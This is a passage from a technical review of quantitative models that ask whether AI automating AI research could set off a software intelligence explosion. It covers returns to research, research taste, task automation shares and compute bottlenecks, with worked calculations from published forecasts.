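Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates of training efficiency cover only the main training run and omit later improvements, such as further training on particular tasks, better instructions, and software that lets a model use tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved a model in particular areas as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally as much as an increase of about 100-fold.

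These gains multiply with those from the main training run, so their growth rates add. If better training doubles efficiency every 8 months and later improvements double it every 16, together they double it about every 5.3 months, and r is 50% larger. But developers may run out of ways to improve a model after training if they never replace the underlying model. A 5-fold gain in one area also does not mean a 5-fold gain in research as a whole.

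Davidson and Houlden correct their estimate of the returns to research in several steps. They start with 1.4 for image recognition, which becomes 2.8 when they convert it into copies. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because the scale of hardware would be fixed.

The last correction accounts for returns getting worse as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden guess that software can improve by about ten factors of ten before reaching those limits, and assume r falls to zero in equal steps along the way. Each factor of ten then lowers r by a tenth of its starting value, or 0.17. They expect about three factors of ten by 2030, which brings r down to 1.2.

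After five corrections, the estimate is close to where it began only because large increases and decreases happened to cancel. Without the increase for improvements after training, the estimate would be about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start. With that increase but without the reduction for fixed hardware, it would be about 2.1, and each doubling of software would speed up the next considerably more than in the original forecast.

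## Judging whether more copies can replace better researchers

A value for r is useful in these models only if a single number can measure all research labour. A researcher who gets ten times as much done then counts the same as ten ordinary ones, so a company can always make up for weak researchers by adding more of them. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI disputes this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He considers it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

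The objection still applies after allowing for losses from parallel work. Suppose Radford makes progress 100 times as fast as one student. If λ is 0.5, the model implies that matching Radford takes 10,000 students instead of 100, but a large enough class can still do it.

The objection can lower η or raise it, depending on the kind of gain. If the students can't do some of Radford's work, doubling their number less than doubles the research they get done, so η for running efficiency falls below 1. But a training gain that produces a system able to do that work may be worth more than any number of extra copies, so η for training efficiency could be higher than in estimates that measure a better system's value in copies. Chan and colleagues use their point about mediocre researchers and a genius only as a reason to expect more from capability gains, but it's also a reason to expect less from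 copies.

### A model with many research tasks

Tadepalli replaces the single total with a continuous range of research tasks. Humans can do all of them, but AI can do only a share, α, called capability. When humans and AI work on the same task, their contributions are added together. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Multiplying efficiency by the fixed stock of chips that run AI researchers gives the amount of AI labour, X, measured in equivalent human researchers.

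Capability and efficiency both rise with the software level, A. One percent more A raises labour, X, by η percent, as in the simpler models, but this labour can now go only to tasks that AI can do. The same increase also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do, 1 − α, by μ percent.

The elasticity of substitution between these tasks, σ, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If σ is 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so extra work on one can't make up for a shortfall in another. Tadepalli keeps σ below 1, which means research needs every task.

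The company does best by putting its H human researchers on the tasks that only humans can do and spreading its AI labour over the rest. Each AI task then gets X/α of work and each human-only task gets H/(1 − α). If σ is 0.5, effective research labour is the harmonic mean of the work on each task:

L = 1 / [α²/X + (1 − α)²/H]

For any other σ between 0 and 1, the formula is

L = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

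Both formulas hold as long as each AI task gets more work than each human-only task. If the AI tasks would get less, the company moves some people to them until every task gets the same amount, and L is H + X. The table shows effective research labour for a company with 1,000 human researchers and a σ of 0.5.

| AI labour, X | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
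| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,636 | 10,989 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,960 | 55,249 | 101,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,996 | 92,507 | 925,840 |
| Unlimited | 4,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

### Why neither kind of progress is enough alone

The first column shows what happens if AI gets cheaper to run but can't do any new tasks. Going from 10,000 AI researchers to a million raises effective labour by only 10%, because the 1,000 humans still have to do half of the tasks. Economists call this a Baumol effect: as some activities become more productive, the ones that don't improve increasingly determine the overall pace. However much AI labour the company has, its total can't exceed

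H / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, halving the share of tasks that only humans can do raises this ceiling fourfold. The same people have half as many tasks to cover, so each task gets twice the work, and those tasks also make up half as large a share of the whole.

The second row shows the opposite problem. A company with 10,000 AI researchers gains almost nothing when the share of tasks they can do rises from 90% to 99%. With a fixed stock of chips, each newly automated task takes AI labour away from the others, and effective labour can never exceed the total number of workers, H + X. Only efficiency gains add AI researchers, which is why Tadepalli compares them to population growth. At a company with a million AI researchers, the same capability gain raises effective labour tenfold, because the tasks only humans could do had been limiting its output.

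In the long run, the passthrough exponent for total research labour is whichever is smaller, η or μ/(1 − σ). A software intelligence explosion therefore has two conditions:

ηr > 1 (the efficiency condition)

μr/(1 − σ) > 1 (the capability condition)

The efficiency condition is the same as the one for full automation, so the objection about weak researchers adds a second test to the earlier one. Suppose η is 1 and r is 1.5, which would produce an explosion in the simpler models. If σ is 0.5 and μ is 0.3, each doubling of the software level removes only 19% of the human-only tasks. The capability condition comes to 0.9, and progress eventually slows. A modeller who sets the exponent for total labour to 1 also assumes that μ/(1 − σ) is at least 1.

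AI can meet the capability condition without doing every task. In this model people always keep some of the tasks, and an explosion can still happen if the share they keep shrinks fast enough.

### Estimating how fast AI takes over research tasks

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates the trend from the time horizon, a measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about 6.9-fold growth a year. Some of that growth came from increases in training compute, which would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, to software, which alone would give about 2.4-fold growth a year.

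The model requires an estimate of how research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths to convert a longer horizon into a larger share of tasks. Tadepalli assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Every doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work. The estimate of k is 1.31, so that fraction is 60%. At that rate, software progress alone would shrink the human-only share by about 69% a year.

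The capability returns are the growth rate of the human ceiling divided by the growth rate of research effort. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by that same growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli then made 200,000 random draws of all six inputs from their plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
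| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Testing efficiency alone gives an explosion in 56% of draws, so on these inputs, adding the capability condition to account for weak researchers lowers the share by only seven percentage points.

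The growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The capability estimate of 3.45 is less certain than its precision suggests. Tadepalli uses 96 tasks on which METR timed professionals. The fit begins at four hours, but only 15 of the tasks took longer than that, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Extending the curve to projects that take weeks or months therefore goes well beyond the data. Starting the fit at one hour instead would lower k to 0.52 and the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 without changing k would also lower the returns to about 1.4. With both changes, they fall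 to about 0.5 and progress slows. METR also designed these tasks as tests, with clear goals and automatic scoring, so the number of long tasks among them may be a poor guide to how AI researchers spend their time.

The evidence for the value of σ is weaker still, because no one has estimated it for human and AI researchers. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation. Economists who choose such values draw on evidence about how well capital replaces labour across the whole economy.

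### When full automation is a reasonable starting point

Chan and colleagues, like Forethought's Davidson and Houlden, start their calculation after AI has automated all AI research. In Tadepalli's terms, α is then 1, the human ceiling disappears and the outcome depends only on the efficiency condition. Tadepalli's own model never reaches full automation, and Tadepalli acknowledges that it is unsuited to studying that case.

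The two approaches can give nearly the same forecast or very different ones, depending on σ. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks today and the human-only share shrinks by 69% a year. After three years, people would do about 1.5% of tasks. If σ is 0.61, the ceiling would be about 45,000 times the human workforce. A company with 2,000 human researchers and 20 million AI ones would be below it, so a model that assumes full automation would be a fair approximation. If σ is 0, the ceiling would be only 65 times the human workforce, and nearly all the AI labour would be useless. A modeller who assumes full automation therefore needs to believe either that AI will do every task or that other work can partly make up for the tasks it can't do.

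Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks among the possible obstacles to an explosion. They think these tasks need not prevent one if automation advances quickly enough, but they base this on a theoretical model that also includes progress in hardware. They say there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would hold research back.

Even if we assume full automation, we also don't know how good the AI researchers are. An AI system might always choose plausible research projects and still choose much worse than Radford would. Tadepalli's model has the same problem on a smaller scale, because quality and quantity remain interchangeable within each task. Once AI can choose projects, doubling the number of systems choosing them counts the same as making their choices twice as good. Tadepalli finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research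 as a whole. It's probably reasonable for writing routine code, but much less so for deciding what to study.

### Research judgement better than any human's

In Tadepalli's model, an AI that chose research directions better than the best human would count only as more efficient at that task. The price data behind the efficiency estimate would mostly miss this gain because they track the cost of reaching a fixed score. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which other forecasters consider the most likely kind.

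The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates this judgement, which it calls research taste, from coding. Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the model, AI first automates coding and later matches the best human researcher's taste, at which point it can automate all AI research. A later milestone is a "Superintelligent AI Researcher", whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher.

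In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Eli Lifland raised a median estimate of the gap in taste between the best researchers and the median researcher from 3.7-fold to 4-fold. If equal gaps multiply taste by equal factors, the superintelligent researcher would get 16 times as much value from each experiment as the best human.

Extra copies are a poor substitute for better research taste because they don't make each experiment more informative, and computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. A modeller could still convert an improvement in taste into an equivalent number of copies. With λ at 0.6, an improvement that makes progress 16 times as fast is equivalent to having about 100 times as many researchers. But that conversion assumes the company could put all of them to use.

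The AI Futures Project expects any software intelligence explosion to come mainly from better taste. In what it calls a taste-only singularity, each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last because of better taste alone, without more chips or better coding. A simplified version shows the condition. Suppose that one percent more A improves taste by τ percent, and that the speed of progress rises in proportion to taste. With everything else fixed,

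growth rate of A = c A^(τ − β)

Progress accelerates if τ is greater than β, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. τ replaces λη in the earlier equation and needs no penalty for parallel work, because choosing better experiments doesn't duplicate other researchers' work.

This model addresses the objection about weak researchers more directly than Tadepalli's, but with less data. Its makers say that only some of its parameter values rest on evidence and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids those guesses by treating taste and software engineering as one skill. It therefore doesn't try to forecast progress after AI automates research, and it warns that the pace could be faster than its results imply if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

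*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that taste far above the human range is possible. The best researchers have almost the same brain size, genes and amount of experience as other people. In a population trillions of times larger, some people with similar brains would presumably have at least ten times the taste of today's best scientists, and quite different kinds of mind could be better still. This is a fair argument against assuming that taste can't exceed the human level, but it gives no estimate of τ, which depends on how quickly AI systems improve.

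The evidence on how AI compares with expert researchers today is mixed. Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. On 92 pairs, they estimate that experienced researchers would be right 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst did no better than chance. But the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research tasks whose answers can be checked. AI may have better research taste in areas where it can learn from clear results.

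The proposal test is also limited because it scores models by their agreement with human researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs could get a low score. Even so, the result fits poorly with Tadepalli's assumption that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, because comparing two proposals presumably takes an expert far less time than many of the coding tasks that the same models complete.

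### Faster research without broader ability

AI's narrow ability to improve algorithms could also accelerate even if its broad ability to do other work does not. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whether broad ability accelerates depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to it and whether that fraction changes as the software improves.

Suppose each one percent rise in A raises the growth rate of A by 0.2%, so algorithmic progress is accelerating. If the same rise in A lowers the elasticity of broad ability with respect to A by 0.3%, the growth rate of broad ability falls by 0.1%. The company's algorithms would improve faster and faster while its models' usefulness in the rest of the economy grew more and more slowly. This could happen if AI surpassed people at optimising algorithms but lacked the data to learn other kinds of work. A modeller can't use even a good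 estimate of η for research to forecast economic growth without also estimating this second elasticity.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also suggest that AI systems doing research might be good at raising benchmark scores but poor at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new surroundings. This gap in ability might not last, since a narrow system working only to raise its scores could discover how to build such models.

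### Temporary spurts

Even algorithmic progress may speed up only for a while if AI helps with some parts of AI development and not others. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that a company needs, whose computing costs add up. AI can improve the second but not the first. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

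Suppose the first process uses 20 units of computing power and the second uses 80. When AI doubles the efficiency of the second, it needs only 40 units, and the total falls from 100 to 60, so overall efficiency rises by 67%. The next doubling raises it by 50%, the third by 33% and the fourth by 20%. Overall efficiency can't rise more than fivefold, however efficient the second process becomes, because the first still needs its 20 units. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.2 after four doublings.

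During the first doublings, progress might satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Someone who estimated the exponents from that period and held them constant would forecast an explosion, even though the process that AI can't improve was about to limit the company's progress. The company would avoid that limit only if AI began to help with that process too. Tadepalli describes a related model by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which AI can pick every apple on a tree up to a certain height. Adding pickers clears the lower branches sooner, but the company then has to wait for an AI that can reach higher.

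A spurt can also end because a process gets close to its natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If a company's kernels use 50% of the chip's capacity, no amount of research can make them more than twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which includes reducing the compute needed to run a model, and to help less with designing new architectures. Reducing the compute needed to run a model can add AI researchers one for one, but a company that doubled its AI workforce by perfecting its kernels could not double it that way again.

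## Allowing for experiments that need computing power

Even if one percent more efficiency adds one percent more research labour, it may add less than one percent more research, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a company uses 20% of its chips to run AI researchers and the other 80% for experiments. If running efficiency doubles, twice as many researchers share the same experimental chips, so each has half as many. The test used so far, whether η times r is above 1, leaves this out. So does the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, although the paper notes that a shortage of experimental compute could hold research back.

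### Combining labour with experimental compute

Let E be experimental compute and L research labour. The simplest way to combine them into a single research input, F, is

F = E^p L^(1−p)

which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. Here p is the percentage rise in research input from one percent more experimental compute. (It is not the p that Davidson and Houlden use for the pace of progress.) If p is 0.4, doubling both inputs doubles F, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 52%. As labour grows without limit, so does research input, but it falls further and further behind. A thousand times the labour gives 63 times the research input.

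In Jones's law, F now takes the place of L, and λ applies to labour and compute together. With chips fixed, one percent more A raises research input by η(1−p) percent, so progress accelerates if

η(1−p)r > 1

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that one percent more labour always adds the same percentage to research input, however few experiments each researcher can run. A more general function drops that assumption:

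F = [pE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−p)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The new parameter, σ, is an elasticity of substitution like the one between research tasks in Tadepalli's model, but between labour and experimental compute. If σ is above 1, labour can replace experiments, and research input eventually grows in proportion to labour. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas. If σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through. The table shows how much research input rises when labour grows and experimental compute doesn't, with p at 0.5. (The first three values of σ are 5/7, 5/6 and 10/11.)

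| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 25,000 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion in each case, with η set to 1. For other values of η, the condition becomes ηr > 1 when σ is above 1 and η(1−p)r > 1 when σ is exactly 1. When σ is below 1, η doesn't affect the condition, which is that β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI. A higher η would bring the company to its ceiling sooner without raising it.

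### An estimate for language models

Greenblatt's figures for language models show how much the labour share matters in the Cobb-Douglas case. Greenblatt estimated that training efficiency grew by a factor of three to four each year, and computing power by a factor of four. The quality-adjusted workforce had roughly doubled each year, which Greenblatt counted as 1.6 times the labour (2^0.7) to allow for losses from working in parallel. To estimate p, Greenblatt guessed, partly from informal polls, that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work 2.5 times more slowly, which makes p about 0.4 because 10^0.4 is about 2.5.

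Greenblatt first compared one year's growth in efficiency with one year's growth in inputs, and concluded that doubling labour would speed up algorithmic progress about 2.3-fold, enough for an explosion. A reader replied that this answer depended on the choice of a year as the period, and Greenblatt accepted the correction. Dividing the logarithmic growth rates, as in the earlier estimates of r, gives the same answer for any period. With efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year,

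growth rate of research input = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 = 0.84

r = ln 3.5 ÷ 0.84 = 1.5

(1−p)r = 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9

With η at 1, progress would therefore slow down slightly. It would accelerate only if η were above 1.11. Small changes in the inputs matter because the result is close to 1. It rises to 0.99 if efficiency grew fourfold a year and falls to 0.79 if it grew threefold. If researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work at a third of the speed, p is 0.48 and the result is 0.72.

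Davidson estimates what a better system is worth in copies, which gives an η of 2. This doubles the 0.9 to 1.8 and changes the forecast from a slowdown to an explosion. But the 1.6 in this calculation already includes the loss from working in parallel, and Davidson's 2 does not. In the same units as the 1.6, Davidson's exponent is 1.4, which gives 1.26. Greenblatt's own first estimate of 1.1 gives 0.99. On these numbers, after allowing for experiments, progress does not accelerate with an η of 1, but it does with a slightly higher η.

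### A calculation from OpenAI's budget

Ho and Whitfill made a similar calculation for OpenAI and got a much lower result. They used logarithmic growth rates of 1.3 a year for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for training efficiency, which correspond to annual growth of 3.7-fold, 2.3-fold and 3-fold. They took p to be compute's share of research spending, about 0.67. Then

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

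(1−p)r = 0.33 × 0.96 = 0.32

An explosion would need an η above 3.2. Ho and Whitfill also apply the labour share of a third to their estimates from counting papers, which lowers the central values from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. With η at 2, the language model estimate would rise back above 1, but the OpenAI figure would not. Dividing by three assumes that the number of papers rises in step with labour and compute combined. If it follows labour alone, and compute has grown faster, the estimates should fall further, to about a quarter on OpenAI's growth rates.

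The growth rates of the inputs look reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading companies grows two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, though that figure includes the cost of serving customers. The growth of training efficiency is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for the main training run of small models, to 10-fold, for all software improvements combined. The OpenAI result would double to 0.66 with 10-fold growth and fall to 0.26 with 2.5-fold growth, the estimate for the main training run of the largest models.

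The spending share is harder to check. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes p 0.59. Ho and Whitfill also got about 0.75 by counting only research staff, including their equity, and using a broader measure of research spending. They averaged the two to get about 0.67. But the $1 billion is listed as "research compute amortization", separately from $3 billion of compute for training models, and Epoch AI says it is not entirely clear what these two figures mean. Epoch AI has also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in total on research and development compute that year. If everything except the tenth that went to final training runs paid for experiments, p would be 0.87 and the result would drop to 0.12. That is probably too extreme, because some of the money paid for other things, such as generating training data, and the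 salary figure leaves out equity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which supports a p close to 0.67.

Spending shares equal the exponents only if a company buys the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wants to do. Otherwise, the shares show only what the company believes each input is worth. Greenblatt's p of 0.4 came from guesses about how researchers would cope with less compute, not from spending shares. Raising p to 0.67 would reduce Greenblatt's 0.9 to 0.38, a larger change than halving η would make. A modeller who estimates η carefully but takes p from someone else's budget analysis may be concentrating on the less important number.

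### What four companies' spending suggests

Whether labour can replace experiments at all depends on σ, which Whitfill and Wu estimated from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two are easy to substitute, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. When the relative price of compute halves, compute per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ, which is 1.4 if σ is 0.5 and 4 if σ is 2. The regression is

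ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

with a separate constant for each company. Across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, and fixed chips would not stop an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The input is the number of such experiments a company can afford, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for frontier training. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests they could not replace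 these experiments with more staff. In this version σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with data errors. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

| Data used | σ for compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
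| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but the main estimate is above 1 and the 0.89 is below it, although only by about one standard error. The estimates for near-frontier experiments are consistently close to zero or negative.

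That consistency is less impressive than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending suggests about nine dollars on research compute for every one on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant. But a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so the regression can't show how companies behaved when that number rose or fell. The regression explains 98% of the variation, largely because training compute appears on both sides of it. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

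One result still favours the near-frontier version. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the estimate of σ enormously, which should not have happened if only the amount of compute mattered. This isn't decisive, since both versions could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Whether experiments have to match the frontier

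The two versions make different assumptions about how useful small experiments remain as the largest systems grow. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute for experiments, and its largest training run grows from 100 units to 1,000. If a one-unit experiment is always informative, the company can run 1,000 experiments both before and after that growth. If an experiment has to be at least a tenth of the size of the largest run, the company can run 100 before and only 10 after.

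Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They read the limited data as suggesting that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they say nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales, but researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and further research could improve those predictions. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, supports the more pessimistic view with evidence that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate.

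Predicting from small runs makes a lasting difference only if researchers keep getting better at it. If an experiment at a thousandth of the frontier scale is always as good as a full-scale one, the company has a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number still doesn't grow over time, so Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ and their conditions for an explosion stay the same.

A need for near-frontier experiments does not rule out an explosion when σ is 1. Davidson pointed out to Greenblatt that if training runs had grown as fast as the supply of chips, the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown. In that case labour alone would have produced the past gains in efficiency, and (1−p)r would be ln 3.5 ÷ ln 1.6, or 2.7, instead of 0.9. The number of such experiments would also stay constant on a fixed stock of chips, so the future would resemble the past in this respect.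 The pessimistic conclusion depends on both a need for near-frontier experiments and a σ below 1.

### Whether the bottleneck arrives late

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) answers an objection from Epoch AI, which had cited a σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that with this σ, and equal weight on the two inputs, progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today. Estimates from across the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap progress at between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace.

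Davidson thinks these figures are a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate them from data where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Most of the studies also cover short periods. Longer-run estimates are closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit the inputs they have, and AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, rather than smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Finally, a company may need only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments, such as better tools around an existing model.

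Davidson's estimate depends most on a judgement about the ceiling itself. With unlimited superintelligent researchers, a company could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. The bottleneck would then have little effect until labour had grown by several factors of ten. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined here as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

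Even if the ceiling on speed is high, acceleration can stop before progress gets near it, because each further percent of labour adds less to research input as labour grows. In the table's second row, with σ at 0.83, one percent more labour adds 0.5% at the start, 0.39% after a tenfold increase and 0.20% after a thousandfold one. If the product that has to exceed 1 starts at 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median, it falls to 1 once labour has grown 5-fold, or 29-fold if σ is 0.91. Full automation could increase labour by more than that almost at once. With σ at 0.83, a company that suddenly had 100 times as much labour would make progress about six times as fast, if λ is 1, and then begin to slow down.

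That could still meet Davidson's definition. If training efficiency normally grows 3.5-fold a year, a 100,000-fold gain in one year requires progress to average about nine times its usual pace, which it can do even while slowing down. A modeller can therefore use the ceiling to judge whether the next year will bring enormous progress, but needs to know how quickly the value of extra labour declines to judge whether progress will sustain its own acceleration.

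### The record since 2012

Greenblatt argues from history that σ can't be low for raw compute. Between 2012, when the image recognition system AlexNet started the deep learning boom, and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million, and the number of people working on leading systems grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If σ were 0.71 and the two inputs had been equally important in 2012, one percent more compute would now add less than 0.02% to research input, and companies would spend almost nothing on extra chips for experiments. In fact they spend more on compute than on researchers. Even with a σ of 0.83, one percent more compute would add only about 0.11%.

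Davidson accepts this argument for raw compute but finds it weaker for near-frontier experiments, because their number hasn't grown nearly as much. But if progress depended on near-frontier experiments, it should have slowed, and it didn't. According to Forethought, the number of these experiments that the world could run fell over ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. In the model, if σ were zero and the number of experiments were constant, research input would not have grown for a decade. Steady progress would then imply that ideas had not become harder to find, contrary to the evidence from nearly every other field.

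However, the world total may not be the right number to use. A company that used to spend $1 million on its largest model and now spends $100 million may have increased its budget for experiments by the same factor. Leading companies could have kept up their own near-frontier experiments while the rest of the world fell behind. The record is therefore stronger evidence against a σ close to zero than against one moderately below 1.

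### When efficiency makes experiments cheaper

The same software improvements that supply more labour can also reduce the cost of experiments. Forethought notes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. To include this in the model, suppose that one percent more A lets the company run ω percent more useful experiments on the same chips. What happens in the long run depends on σ:

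| σ | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | r × (the smaller of ω and η) > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × (pω + (1−p)η) > 1 |
| Above 1 | r × (the larger of ω and η) > 1 |

If ω and η are both 1, labour and experiments grow together, the ceiling disappears and all three conditions become r > 1. This is the best reply to the compute objection, which assumes that an essential input stays fixed.

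But if efficiency gains will reduce the computing power each experiment needs, they must have done so in the past too, and estimates of r have to allow for that. In Greenblatt's example, with ω at 1, useful experiments grew 14-fold a year (4 × 3.5) rather than fourfold. That lowers r from 1.5 to 0.94, and with η at 1 the product is also 0.94, almost the same as the original 0.9. The η needed for acceleration is still 1.11, and ω cancels out of that threshold whenever σ is 1, because the historical data already include any benefit from needing less computing power. Modellers can use the reply to remove a ceiling, but not to raise the forecast from a Cobb-Douglas function.

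If useful experiments have to grow in step with frontier models, the reply fails and ω is zero. Suppose a company has 900 units of compute for experiments and uses 100 for its largest training run, so it can run nine full-scale experiments. If training efficiency doubles, a system as good as the old one takes only 50 units, and the company could run 18 experiments of that quality. But if it uses the gain to train a better system with the full 100 units, a full-scale experiment also needs 100 units, and the company can still run only nine. Whitfill and Wu point out that the efficiency gain applies equally to research and to frontier training, so it cancels out.

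The company could avoid this by keeping its systems at the same level of ability for a while. Each efficiency gain would then reduce the computing power needed for full-scale experiments, and ω would be 1. But η is 2 only if the company uses training gains to build better researchers. Otherwise it gets only extra copies, and η for training efficiency is between 0.5 and 1, as discussed earlier. If experiments must match the frontier, a modeller can therefore assume better researchers or experiments that need less computing power, but not both from the same gain. With σ below 1, a company that builds better researchers has an ω of zero and runs into the ceiling, even with an η of 2. A company that keeps ability fixed accelerates only if r is above 1/η, which is between 1 and 2.

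## Running a forecast with different exponents

Chan and colleagues published every step behind their estimate of a tenfold faster pace, so anyone can repeat the calculation with a different exponent. Like most such forecasts, their estimate leaves out shortages of computing power and data, which makes the effect of the exponent easier to see.

### The published forecast, line by line

The calculation starts from Jones's law and assumes that AI does all the research and that research labour is proportional to the software level. The result is

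growth rate of A = c A^(λ−β)

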